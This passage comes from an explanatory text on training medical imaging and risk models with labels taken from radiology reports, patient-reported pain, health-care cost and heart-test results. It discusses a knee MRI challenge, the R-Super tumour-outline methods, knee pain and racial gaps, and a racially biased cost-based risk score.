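| MCL tear | 9 | 7 / 2 / 0 | 0 of 49 | 0.992 | 0.846 |
| Osteoarthritis behind the kneecap | 21 | 10 / 6 / 5 | 0 of 37 | 0.945 | 0.809 |
| Effusion | 35 | 18 / 13 / 4 | 2 of 23 | 0.820 | 0.957 |
| Synovitis | 27 | 11 / 2 / 14 | 3 of 31 | 0.783 | 0.840 |
| Contusion | 19 | 17 / 1 / 1 | 15 of 39 | 0.865 | 0.947 |

Doctors often order a knee MRI to find out whether a ligament is torn, so radiologists nearly always report whether it is, and on the ACL they almost always agreed with the experts. They agreed much less often on effusion. Of the 35 knees in which the experts saw an effusion, radiologists reported it as present in 18 and absent in 13, and didn't mention it in 4.

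Only 4 of the 17 missed effusions were omissions, so a developer who filled in only the blanks would not reach the other 13. Synovitis looks more like the chest X-ray problem, with 14 of 27 cases unmentioned. Kooklan tried filling in the blanks, using the image model's prediction wherever the report didn't mention a finding and the report label everywhere else. The AUC for effusion stayed at 0.820, and the average over all findings fell slightly, to 0.886.

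The contusion labels erred in the other direction and were positive in 15 of the 39 knees where the experts saw no contusion. Radiologists often describe a contusion as bone marrow swelling, so the language model may have labeled other marrow swelling as contusion, but Kooklan didn't check the report texts.

The osteoarthritis row shows an AUC of 0.945, even though the reports affirmed only 10 of 21 cases. The language model had given the 11 missed cases a median probability of 0.18, compared with 0.07 for knees the experts considered free of osteoarthritis. The wording of those reports apparently hinted at the disease, which was enough to raise the AUC because it depends only on how cases rank against non-cases.

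### How a model can beat the reports it learned from

For effusions, the image model was trained only on report labels, yet its readings matched the experts' much better than the reports did. Kooklan explains the reports' errors by saying that the reporting radiologists and the experts used different thresholds for how much fluid counts as an effusion. Many radiologists write "effusion" only when they judge the fluid to be more than normal, and that judgement varies.

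Suppose experts call a moderate amount of fluid an effusion, but radiologists report an effusion in 10% of knees with a little fluid, 50% with a moderate amount and 95% with a lot. Two knees with the same moderate amount can have opposite labels, depending on who wrote the report. A model given only the images has little information about who wrote it, so it scores both knees at about 0.5 and knees with a little fluid at about 0.1. It therefore ranks every knee with a moderate amount above every knee with a little, as the experts would, even though only half of the moderate-fluid knees were labeled as having an effusion.

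For the ACL, there was almost no such disagreement to average out. The reports were nearly always right, so the image model could only add its own mistakes in reading the scan.

The advantage is only in ranking. As with the enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a hospital would have to lower the cut-off to catch the moderate cases, and it would need expert labels to choose the new cut-off.

### A better target without a better model

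The average of the two sources agreed more closely with the experts. Kooklan then trained one image network on this average and another of the same kind on the report labels alone. On the main part of the hidden test, they scored 0.872 and 0.877 respectively. Kooklan submitted the network trained on report labels after the deadline, so it didn't count in the competition, but it was tested on the same exams.

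Before the hidden test, the better target had seemed to help, but the gain may have come from flaws in the comparison. Kooklan had split the training exams into five groups and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. On the 58 expert-labelled exams, the network trained on the average scored 0.876, compared with 0.857 for the network trained on the other target. However, the image model's makers had split the exams differently, so an exam that Kooklan held out could have helped to train the image model. That model's predictions then served as targets for the other exams, so information about the held-out exam could leak into training. Kooklan had also changed the code between the two runs. On the one group where the code matched, the two targets gave results too close to separate.

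The hidden test had no such leak, but each target had only one training run, so a gap of 0.005 could easily be chance. Kooklan doesn't take it as evidence that report labels are the better target. Plausibly, there was no gain because the second network was already averaging out the radiologists' disagreements by itself, though Kooklan didn't test this. The image model had learned from the same reports and scans, so its predictions contained no new information from the experts.

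Eight of the top ten teams published their methods, and seven of those had a language model read the training scans, usually along with the reports. According to the second-placed team's figures, quoted by Kooklan, agreement with the experts on the 58 exams rose from 0.899 for labels from reports alone to 0.942 for labels that also used the images. For effusion, it rose from 0.806 to 0.975. That team scored 0.960 on the hidden test, but its entry differed from Kooklan's in many other ways, and none of the published accounts isolates the labels' contribution.

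### When agreement with reports misleads

Kooklan found a case where using the reports to make development choices would have gone wrong. Developers are tempted to use them because only 58 exams have expert labels, while the reports contain 39,248 statements that a finding is present or absent. Using the scanner details recorded in every MRI file, Kooklan calculated how often each finding was reported as present for each make or model of scanner, then moved a model's scores slightly towards that rate.

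The adjustment raised agreement with the reports by 0.003 for each of the three sets of scores Kooklan tried it on, so a developer who looked only at the reports would have kept it. Agreement with the experts changed by between −0.003 and +0.002. The likely reason is that a scanner identifies a hospital, and radiologists at one hospital may write "synovitis" far more readily than those at another. Knowing the scanner then helps to predict what the radiologist will write, but gives no information about the knee.

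58 exams are too few to detect a real improvement as small as 0.003. The fifth-placed team saw a similar but larger effect when exams from one hospital appeared in both the training and test groups. AUC rose by 0.019 against report labels but did not rise on the 58 expert-labelled exams.

### Auditing report labels with a small expert sample

A sample like the 58 exams is far too small to train on, but it can show which report labels to trust. For each finding, a developer can count how often the report affirms, denies or doesn't mention what the experts saw, and how often it affirms something they didn't see. The developer can treat findings the report doesn't mention as unknown, and can check the label-extracting software when reports seem to affirm a finding too often. When reports often deny a finding the experts saw, as with effusion, the images need to be read again.

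A sample of 58 exams can reveal a large problem. The reports affirmed 23 of 24 ACL tears, which is consistent with a true rate of about 80% to 99%, and 18 of 35 effusions, which is consistent with a rate of about 36% to 67%. These ranges don't overlap. But the sample had only 9 MCL tears, and the reports affirmed 7 of them, which is consistent with a rate of about 45% to 94%. Because a random sample will contain few cases of a rare finding, an auditor may need to select more exams that are likely to show it.

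The same 58 exams also become a less reliable test as they are reused. Every team tuned its labels on them, and Kooklan used them for dozens of comparisons, some of which would have come out well by luck. Kooklan calls all the results exploratory and suggests that organisers hold back a second expert-labelled set until the end.

The experts' labels are opinions, like the chest X-ray panel's votes, and nobody compared them with what a surgeon found inside the knee. The organisers released only the final label for each finding, so Kooklan couldn't tell how often the two experts disagreed, or how much of the gap between reports and experts is ordinary disagreement between readers. It is unclear from the challenge material whether the experts had seen the reports. If they had, the agreement on ligament tears would be less impressive.

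### Training tumour outlines from reports

Reports look like much better value when the alternative is drawing tumours by hand. Developers normally train a model to outline tumours on CT using masks, which are three-dimensional outlines drawn by a radiologist. One mask can take 30 minutes. In *Report Supervision*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a private collection of 3,488 pancreatic tumour masks at Johns Hopkins Hospital took eight radiologists five years and cost millions of dollars. They gathered 41,418 CT scans with reports from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and nearby institutions in about a month, at no monetary cost.

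Their method, R-Super, uses more of the report than a yes-or-no label. A language model extracts the number, diameters and locations of the tumours, for example one 2 cm tumour in the head of the pancreas. Two penalties, or losses, then measure how far the outlining model's output differs from that description.

The Volume Loss compares total size. It treats a tumour with one reported diameter *d* as a ball, with volume π*d*³/6, so a 2 cm tumour has a volume of about 4,190 mm³. The outlining model gives every small cube of the scan a probability of being tumour, and the sum of these over the organ, multiplied by the volume of a cube, gives a predicted volume *V*. If the reported volume is *R*, the penalty is

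|*V* − *R*| / (*V* + *R* + 500),

minus a small allowance that brings it to zero when the two volumes are within about 10% of each other. For the 2 cm tumour, outlining nothing costs 0.84 and outlining twice the right volume costs only 0.27. Bassi and colleagues wanted this imbalance because a heavy penalty for outlining too much could teach the model to outline nothing. A separate term penalises tumour outlined outside the organ.

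The Ball Loss handles the number and position of tumours. It slides a ball of the reported diameter across the model's output to find where the probabilities inside the ball have the highest sum. Within a slightly larger ball at that spot, it selects the most probable cubes, enough to fill 80% of the reported volume, and training raises their probabilities. Training ignores a thin margin around these cubes because tumour borders are uncertain. If the report lists several tumours, the search repeats from the largest to the smallest. Training lowers the probabilities everywhere else.

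The report never gives the tumour's exact position, so the Ball Loss depends on the model's best guess, which is often wrong early in training. Bassi and colleagues argue that wrong guesses don't recur consistently from patient to patient, while real tumours keep matching their descriptions. Their results on the UCSF test scans fit this argument. For pancreatic tumours, the Ball Loss alone reached an AUC of 0.82, the Volume Loss alone 0.89 and the two together 0.90.

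When a report mentions a tumour but gives no size or number, R-Super only requires the model to outline at least one small tumour in that organ. When a report mentions no tumour, R-Super penalises the model for outlining any. It therefore treats an unmentioned tumour as absent, as the chest X-ray collections did. Bassi and colleagues themselves cite a finding that radiologists miss more than half of small pancreatic tumours at first read. Because the disease is rare, few of the scans whose reports mention no tumour are likely to contain one, but R-Super trains the model to leave those tumours out.

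### What the reports added, and how the tests were scored

In the first experiment, Bassi and colleagues added 6,718 scans with reports to public collections of masks. In the largest, they added all 41,418 to the Johns Hopkins masks. These are the results for detecting pancreatic tumours:

| Test scans | Masks used in training | Reference for the test | AUC, masks only | AUC, masks and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
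| Johns Hopkins | 344 | Radiologists' outlines | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| UCSF | 344 | Reports | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Basel, Switzerland | 3,488 | Reports | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| UCSF, without contrast dye | 3,488 | Reports | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The Johns Hopkins row in this table is the best evidence that the model learned about tumours from the reports, rather than reporting habits, because that hospital supplied no training data for the experiment and the test there didn't rely on reports. The model's outlines also matched the radiologists' more closely there, with the Dice score rising from 0.51 to 0.59, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match. But the test had only 100 scans, half of them with tumours, and the 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap (0.75 to 0.92 and 0.85 to 0.97).

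The gain was larger at UCSF, where the training reports came from. Some of the difference may come from the model learning what UCSF radiologists tend to write, as in the knee challenge, and some from training on scans of the hospital's own patients, taken on its own scanners. In Basel, where the model had the most masks to begin with, reports raised the share of tumours found from 72% to 80% with no more false alarms. Detection of kidney tumours improved less. With 1,674 masks, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.78, but with 50 it fell from 0.68 to 0.66.

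The jump on scans without contrast dye occurred because the reports covered 4,809 such scans and the Johns Hopkins masks covered none. Radiologists can hardly see pancreatic tumours without dye, let alone outline them. But a radiologist who wrote one of those reports may have known about the tumour from another scan, in which case the report recorded something the image barely showed.

R-Super also tolerated errors in the extracted descriptions. Bassi and colleagues corrupted the descriptions for 10% of the tumour scans by moving, resizing, adding or deleting tumours, and no AUC fell by more than five points. But they chose the errors at random, so the test provides little evidence about tumours that radiologists systematically miss. When they replaced the language model with a much smaller one, which made real mistakes, AUC at Johns Hopkins fell from 0.92 to 0.84, compared with 0.90 when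 20% of the tumour scans had random errors. Perhaps the small model made more mistakes, or perhaps it repeated the same ones.

*RT-Super* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested R-Super against an outcome. The group trained models to find tumours of the spleen, oesophagus and uterus, for which public masks are scarce. The test set from UCSF had 353 scans from patients with pathologist-confirmed cancer and 148 scans without tumours. Trained on reports without masks, R-Super found 84% of the cancers on average, with a specificity of 86%. A model trained only on whether each report mentioned a tumour found 59%, with a specificity of 82%. Adding 767 masks raised R-Super's figures to 86% and 90%. These results are slightly inflated because each model's cut-off was chosen to work best on the test scans.

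RT-Super adds the patient's other scans to training. A "teacher" network outlines the tumour on each scan using all of the patient's scans and reports, including later scans on which the tumour may have grown and become easier to see. A "student" network, given one scan and no report, learns to copy those outlines. On 55 scans with masks from a hospital in Istanbul, this raised the average Dice score of models trained without masks from 0.16 to 0.30. When training included the 767 masks, R-Super and RT-Super both reached 0.41.

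When two radiologists outlined tumours in the same test set, their outlines overlapped with a Dice score of 0.66 for the spleen, 0.62 for the uterus and 0.50 for the oesophagus, so a perfect 1 would be the wrong standard for any of them. At 0.50, if the two outlines are the same size, half of what each radiologist marked lies outside the other's outline.

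## Choosing an outcome: patients' pain and health-care cost

Two American studies examined models trained on something other than experts' opinions of images. In one, researchers trained a network on patients' own reports of pain and found information in X-rays that radiologists' standard grade does not capture. In the other, researchers found that a risk score was racially biased because its makers had trained it to predict health-care spending. Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both studies.

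### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

Osteoarthritis wears away a joint's cartilage and changes the bone around it. Doctors usually rate its severity in the knee from an X-ray, using the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Grade 0 means no disease, 1 doubtful, 2 minimal, 3 moderate and 4 severe. In a common version, grade 2 requires definite bone spurs, grade 3 adds definite narrowing of the gap between the bones, and grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing and deformed bone ends.

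The grade comes from *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957), which proposed a five-grade scale with a set of standard images to help readers agree. Kellgren had earlier found that observers disagreed widely about X-rays of the hand. According to *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016), Kellgren and Lawrence tested the scale with two readers and 510 X-rays of eight kinds of joint, from 85 people aged 55 to 64 in an urban population. The two readers' grades for knees had a correlation of 0.83, the highest of any joint.

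The grade matches the joint itself less well. A later study of 632 patients, which Kohn and colleagues review, compared the grade with what surgeons saw through a camera inside the joint. The correlation was only 0.30 or 0.42, depending on the angle of the X-ray. The scale also doesn't make clear how to grade a knee that has lost cartilage without growing spurs, and it ignores arthritis behind the kneecap. Some American insurers still want to see the grade before they approve a knee replacement, so anything it misses can affect who gets surgery.

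### A network trained on pain

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Researchers had often attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues (2021) considered another explanation, that the grade does not capture some of the damage that hurts. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses their work as its case study and describes the work's novelty as building an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

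Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Participants filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. The answers gave a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means no pain. Each observation was one knee at one visit, and the researchers had 36,369 observations from 4,172 people. They trained a network on 25,049 of these and tested it on the other 11,320, which came from 1,295 different people.

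The network took only the X-ray as input and learned mainly to predict the pain score. It also learned to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, which helped steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. The network could therefore learn from the experts' descriptions without being limited to them.

To measure how much of the racial gap a severity measure accounts for, the researchers fitted the equation

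pain = *a* + *b* × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + *c* × severity.

Here *b* is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees have the same severity. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the severity measure and once with the network's predicted pain, then repeated the comparison for income and education:

| Patients compared with everyone else | Gap in pain score | Gap left after the grade | Gap left after the network's score |
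|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income under $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| No college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

For race, the 95% intervals were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network.

The network was still poor at predicting how much any one person's knee hurt. Its scores accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. It could do better on the racial gap because that gap depends only on group averages. The figures imply that the network rated Black patients' knees about five points worse on average.

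### Does the signal come from the knee?

A pain score also reflects a person's mood, other illnesses and readiness to complain. A knee X-ray doesn't show these directly, so most of their influence acts as random error in the training target. The danger is that some of them correlate with something an X-ray does show, possibly body weight or race. The blog post *Non-Causal Inference* reports that networks can tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient is Black, with an AUC of up to 0.99, though its author suspects that much of this comes from quirks of the datasets. If the pain network had recognised Black patients and learned that they report more pain, it could have appeared to explain the gap without finding anything wrong with their knees.

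Pierson's team found that a one-point difference in the network's prediction was associated with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. This fell only to 0.83 after they adjusted for race, income and education, and to 0.77 when they adjusted instead for many factors, including age, sex, body-mass index, past injury and recruitment site. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group and every weight band. When they trained it on data from four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade.

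The network also did more than combine known features in a new way. Adjusting for the grade and the other 18 features left the 0.94 almost unchanged, at 0.95. About a fifth of the observations also had an MRI scan that radiologists had scored. In those, the network's reading of the X-ray accounted for 52% of the racial gap, while a summary of the radiologists' MRI scores accounted for 2%.

These checks rule out a network that only recognises race, but they don't show how much of the 43% came from recognising it. A score that mixed real knee damage with a cue to race would also pass them.

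Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence on this point. They retrained the network on data without any Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on same-sized sets that left out other patients instead. The network trained without Black patients couldn't have learned that Black patients report more pain, but it still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, or by about 20%. The networks trained on diverse data reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade on average, or by a little over 40%.

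The researchers conclude that diverse training data helped the network, presumably by giving it more examples of damage that is more common in Black patients. That is plausible, but part of the difference could have come from a cue to race, so the 20% figure is safer.

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, went further in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), saying that "the pain is in the knee". But more than half of the racial gap remained after adjusting for the network's score, and pain in the knee can have causes outside it. Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020), in *Pain the next public health challenge*, found that physically demanding jobs and obesity each account for about a third of the difference in knee pain between education groups. Years of heavy lifting might visibly damage a knee, or might make a knee with the same visible damage hurt more. A network trained on X-rays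 could pick up only the visible damage.

Nobody has identified which feature the network detected. One outside expert guessed in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that it may be places where bone is starting to harden just under the cartilage. Until someone identifies the feature, a surgeon can't check whether an operation would remove it.

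### Later attempts to predict pain

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained new networks on more than 50,000 knee images from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative. The predictions accounted for 14% of the variation in pain, a similar result. The typical error was 15.7 points, compared with about 17 from guessing the average for every knee. The AUC for extreme pain (a score below 40) was 0.78.

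They also looked at knees whose grade did not match the patient's pain. Of 3,668 knees with grade 0, 710 had a pain score of 86.1 or lower, and the network identified 404 of them. The value of that result depends on how many painless knees the network also flagged. With a similar cut-off of 90, and across all grades, the network identified 62% of the painful knees but also flagged 39% of the rest. It did worse on knees with grade 4 and little pain, identifying only 13 of 88.

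Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues studied a different population in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, using X-rays from 17,157 patients at Emory, a health system in Georgia. The pain scores came from ordinary care and ran from 0 to 10. All of their models had a typical error of about 2.5 points, which is large when the median score in every demographic group was between 4 and 6. The errors were similar across races, but we can't tell from this whether the models accounted for any racial gap in pain, because a model that guesses near the middle for everyone could also have similar errors across races.

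### From predicting pain to recommending surgery

Pierson's team simulated what would happen if surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade. They counted a knee as potentially eligible for replacement if it had both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis, and set the cut-offs so that the grade and the network classified the same number of knees as severe. Using the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible from 11% to 22%, and lowered the share that were severely painful but not eligible from 51% to 40%.

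The simulation counted pain as severe if the score was 86.1 or below, a lenient threshold that 38% of all knees in the test set met. It is therefore much better evidence of how the ranking of knees would change than of how many people should have an operation. The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative because they couldn't observe how surgeons decide.

The network learned how much a knee hurts now, but a surgeon needs to know how much less it would hurt after an operation. Two patients could have the same pain and the same network score for different reasons. The network may have detected damaged bone in the first, which a replacement would remove, and signs of heavy body weight in the second, which would still strain the new joint. Only the first may gain much from surgery, and a surgeon couldn't tell the two apart from the score.

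The network's score predicted future pain. Among people with the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. This makes it less likely that the network was detecting a passing bad mood, but it doesn't measure the effect of an operation.

Roughly one in five patients has a poor long-term result after a knee replacement. Riddle, Jiranek and Hayes (2014), in *Use of a Validated Algorithm to Judge the Appropriateness of Total Knee Arthroplasty*, cite studies from outside the United States in which about 20% of these operations were judged inappropriate. The existing grade has no great advantage here, because no trial has specifically shown that the benefit of surgery depends on how the X-ray looks. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow patients with low grades and high network scores, ideally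 after randomly assigning some of them to surgery.

The answer would matter for many patients. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, sorted 20,030 Emory patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group of 7,238 had far more pain than their grades would suggest, with an average score of about 8 out of 10. Black patients made up 54% of that group and 39% of the whole sample. Patients in that group were less likely to have a knee replacement later than those in the group with the most visible damage, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The study doesn't test whether a replacement would have helped them. Software assigned the grades, so it would also miss anything that radiologists miss because of the grading scale.

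### A risk score trained on cost

With knee pain, the outcome revealed something missing from an expert description. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the outcome was the problem. Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

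Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used score at a large academic hospital, with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, using a year of insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

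Among patients whose scores were at the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also tended to have worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

The score still predicted cost accurately. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients got less care for a given level of illness, and insurers paid $1,801 less a year for them than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Insurers also spent more on emergency visits and dialysis for Black patients, and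 less on specialists and planned surgery.

An accurate cost prediction can be unfair to patients with poor access to care, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a patient with easy access to care costs $2,000 a year for each illness, and one with poor access costs $1,600. The first patient has four illnesses and the second has five. Both cost $8,000, so a perfect cost model gives them the same score, although the second has 25% more illnesses. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't help, because the claims data still include last year's low spending, which predicts next year's well.

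As with the findings that radiologists left out of chest X-ray reports, the model learns a product, here illness multiplied by the spending on each illness. When spending per illness differs between two groups, the score can rank a sicker patient from one group below a less sick patient from the other.

Testing the score against cost is another form of the circular test, so it couldn't reveal the problem. The Society of Actuaries measured how accurately the ten most widely used risk tools, including this one, predicted cost.

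### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, on the same kind of data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They looked at who landed in the top 3% of each:

| Training target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
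|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The usual measures of accuracy did little to reveal the problem. Each model predicted its own target better than the other models did, but only by a few percentage points, while the share of Black patients almost doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who compared the models only on how well they found expensive patients would have chosen the one trained to predict total cost and missed this difference.

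The study's best-known figure is a larger increase in the share of Black patients among those automatically selected, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used illnesses that patients turned out to have, information no model has in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice.

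The doctors who made the final choice corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training method the same but tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

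Total cost had some merit as a target, because one aim of these programmes is to save money, and a health system that wants to forecast its budget should predict cost. But the programmes work mainly by helping patients to manage their illnesses and avoid emergencies, so illness is closer to what matters. Illness is still a stand-in, because a health system wants to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help. To choose patients by illness, it would have to assume, like the knee surgeons, that those who are worst off have the most to gain.

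### Recording an outcome alike for everyone

An outcome can correct an expert's error only if it measures what matters and is recorded the same way for everyone. As a measure of illness, cost met neither condition. It measures spending, which insurers record precisely but only when a patient gets care. The pain score did much better, because the Osteoarthritis Initiative asked all its participants the same questions about each knee at scheduled visits, whether or not they had sought treatment. However, patients from different backgrounds may still use the same scale differently, and the score does not measure the benefit of surgery.

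Counting chronic conditions only partly fixes the problem. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the hospital study, though sicker, averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients. The count therefore probably understates their illness, and may also understate the bias. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

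Collecting an outcome evenly takes deliberate effort, and some data still go missing. Hill and colleagues report that the Osteoarthritis Initiative was missing 10% of clinic visit data after one year and 35% after eight. The gaps are bigger in ordinary care. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues identified 33,553 Emory patients with knee osteoarthritis, and 13,523 of them had no knee pain score on file within 90 days of their X-ray.

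## Heart attack testing, where the outcome is known only for patients who were tested

A hospital can find out whether a patient has a blocked coronary artery only with an expensive test that very few emergency department patients get. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a model on the results of that test and used the model to look for mistakes in how doctors chose whom to test. About 97% of visits at the hospital they studied had no test result, so they had to find other evidence about those patients.

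### The test result as the training target

In a typical heart attack, a blockage stops blood from reaching part of the heart. Symptoms alone can't settle the diagnosis, because acid reflux or a pinched nerve can also cause chest pain. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through an artery to the heart. The doctor can use the same tube to place a stent, a small mesh cylinder that holds the artery open. *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) puts the cost at about $28,000 and the risk of stroke at 0.44%. Doctors can begin with a stress test, for example on a treadmill with a heart monitor, which costs about $4,000. But a stress test can only suggest a blockage, and catheterisation must then confirm it.

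The data covered 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to a large American teaching hospital between January 2010 and May 2015, excluding people aged 80 or over and those too ill to benefit from treatment. Doctors ordered one or both tests after 7,320 visits. The yield, meaning the share of these visits that led to a stent or open-heart surgery within ten days, was 14.6%.

The training target was whether a test led to treatment, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer take to mean that the test found a blockage. The target therefore depends on a cardiologist's decision to treat. But the cardiologist decides after seeing how blood flows through the artery, and is not the doctor who ordered the test.

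Mullainathan and Obermeyer could have trained the model to predict the doctors' decisions instead, which would have given every visit a label. In his slides, Obermeyer describes substituting human judgement in this way as the common solution in medical AI. Because they chose to predict the outcome, they had only 5,188 tested visits to train a model with more than 16,000 input variables.

Those inputs came from the patient's records over the previous two years, plus the main symptom that a nurse noted on arrival. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out everything recorded later in the visit. Doctors order a blood test for heart damage when they already suspect a heart problem, so even the presence of a result would have revealed the doctor's suspicion. To learn from the untested patients too, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained separate models to predict which of those patients would soon have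 heart trouble, and used the predictions as further inputs.

### Why a similar record can mean a different risk

Selective labels are outcomes known only for the cases an earlier decision-maker chose to test, treat or release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) attributes the difficulty of learning from them to information that the decision-maker used but that is missing from the data. If that information also predicts the outcome, labeled cases differ from unlabeled ones even when their records are identical.

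Suppose 1,000 patients have the same age, medical history and main symptom. A doctor sees that 200 of them are grey and sweating, and tests only those. Of the 200, 80 have a blockage. Of the 800 who look well, 40 have one, but nobody finds out. A model trained only on the records and test results has no information about how the patients looked, so it learns that patients like these have a 40% risk. It therefore predicts 320 blockages among the 800, eight times the true number. Training on ten times as many patients would produce the same 40%, because doctors would still test only the ones who were grey and sweating.

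In the quarter of the hospital's patients that Mullainathan and Obermeyer had held back to check the model, doctors had found 266 blockages. The model's predictions, taken at face value, implied another 2,738 among high-risk patients whom nobody had tested. A naive researcher would have concluded that doctors were missing about nine in ten heart attacks.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought that was implausible, and used electrocardiograms (ECGs) to check whether the doctors had useful information that the model lacked. An ECG traces the heart's electrical activity. Doctors see it during the visit, but the main model didn't include it. About 29% of visits had one. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whose ECG showed ST elevation, a warning sign of heart attack, were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested and, if tested, 25 points more likely to need treatment. The doctors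 were therefore making good use of the ECGs.

A new model that also used the tracings gave a lower risk for 97.5% of the patients who had them, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. In the example of the 1,000, adding a column for "grey and sweating" would likewise cut the estimate for the 800 from 40% to 5%.

The 97.5% probably overstates how much the tracings contributed. The new model had a different training target, which counted treatment for tested patients and later heart trouble for untested ones. Its inputs also included whether the doctor had ordered a test. Both changes could lower the predictions for untested patients even if the tracings added nothing. The ST elevation result doesn't have this problem. The ECG is also only one piece of the information that doctors have and the model lacks.

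Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to sort patients into groups by predicted risk, not to fill in the missing test results. They then looked at what had happened to each group.

### Tests that rarely found anything

The comparison is simple for tested patients because their results are known. If doctors had good but unrecorded reasons for testing people who looked low-risk on paper, those tests should have found a fair number of blockages.

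| Predicted risk (fifths of tested patients) | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year gained | Share of all visits at this risk with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| All | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

Doctors ran about 90 tests for every patient they treated in the lowest group, and between two and three in the highest. To get the cost per life-year, Mullainathan and Obermeyer added up the costs of testing and treatment, including strokes caused by catheterisation, and divided the total by the years of life that treatment should save. Based on clinical trials, they assumed that a stent reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%.

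American health economists often treat anything under $150,000 per life-year as worth paying for. The average test met that standard, but 62% of tests did not, and the model could have identified those tests from information available when the patient arrived.

Selective labels are not much of a problem for this part of the study, because it doesn't rely on guesses about untested patients. If cardiologists sometimes place stents that patients don't need, the true yield is even lower and the waste greater. The calculation assumes that a negative test is worth nothing, as Obermeyer acknowledges in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*. Some patients and doctors would value the reassurance.

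Part of the waste came from the kind of test rather than the choice of patient. According to the appendix, stress tests used on their own cost more than $450,000 per life-year even in the highest-risk fifth of patients. A hospital wouldn't need a model to stop using them that way.

### Heart attacks among the untested

The table also shows that 62% of patients in the highest-risk group were not tested. The model's predictions for these patients differed from their doctors' judgments, and there are no test results to show which were right.

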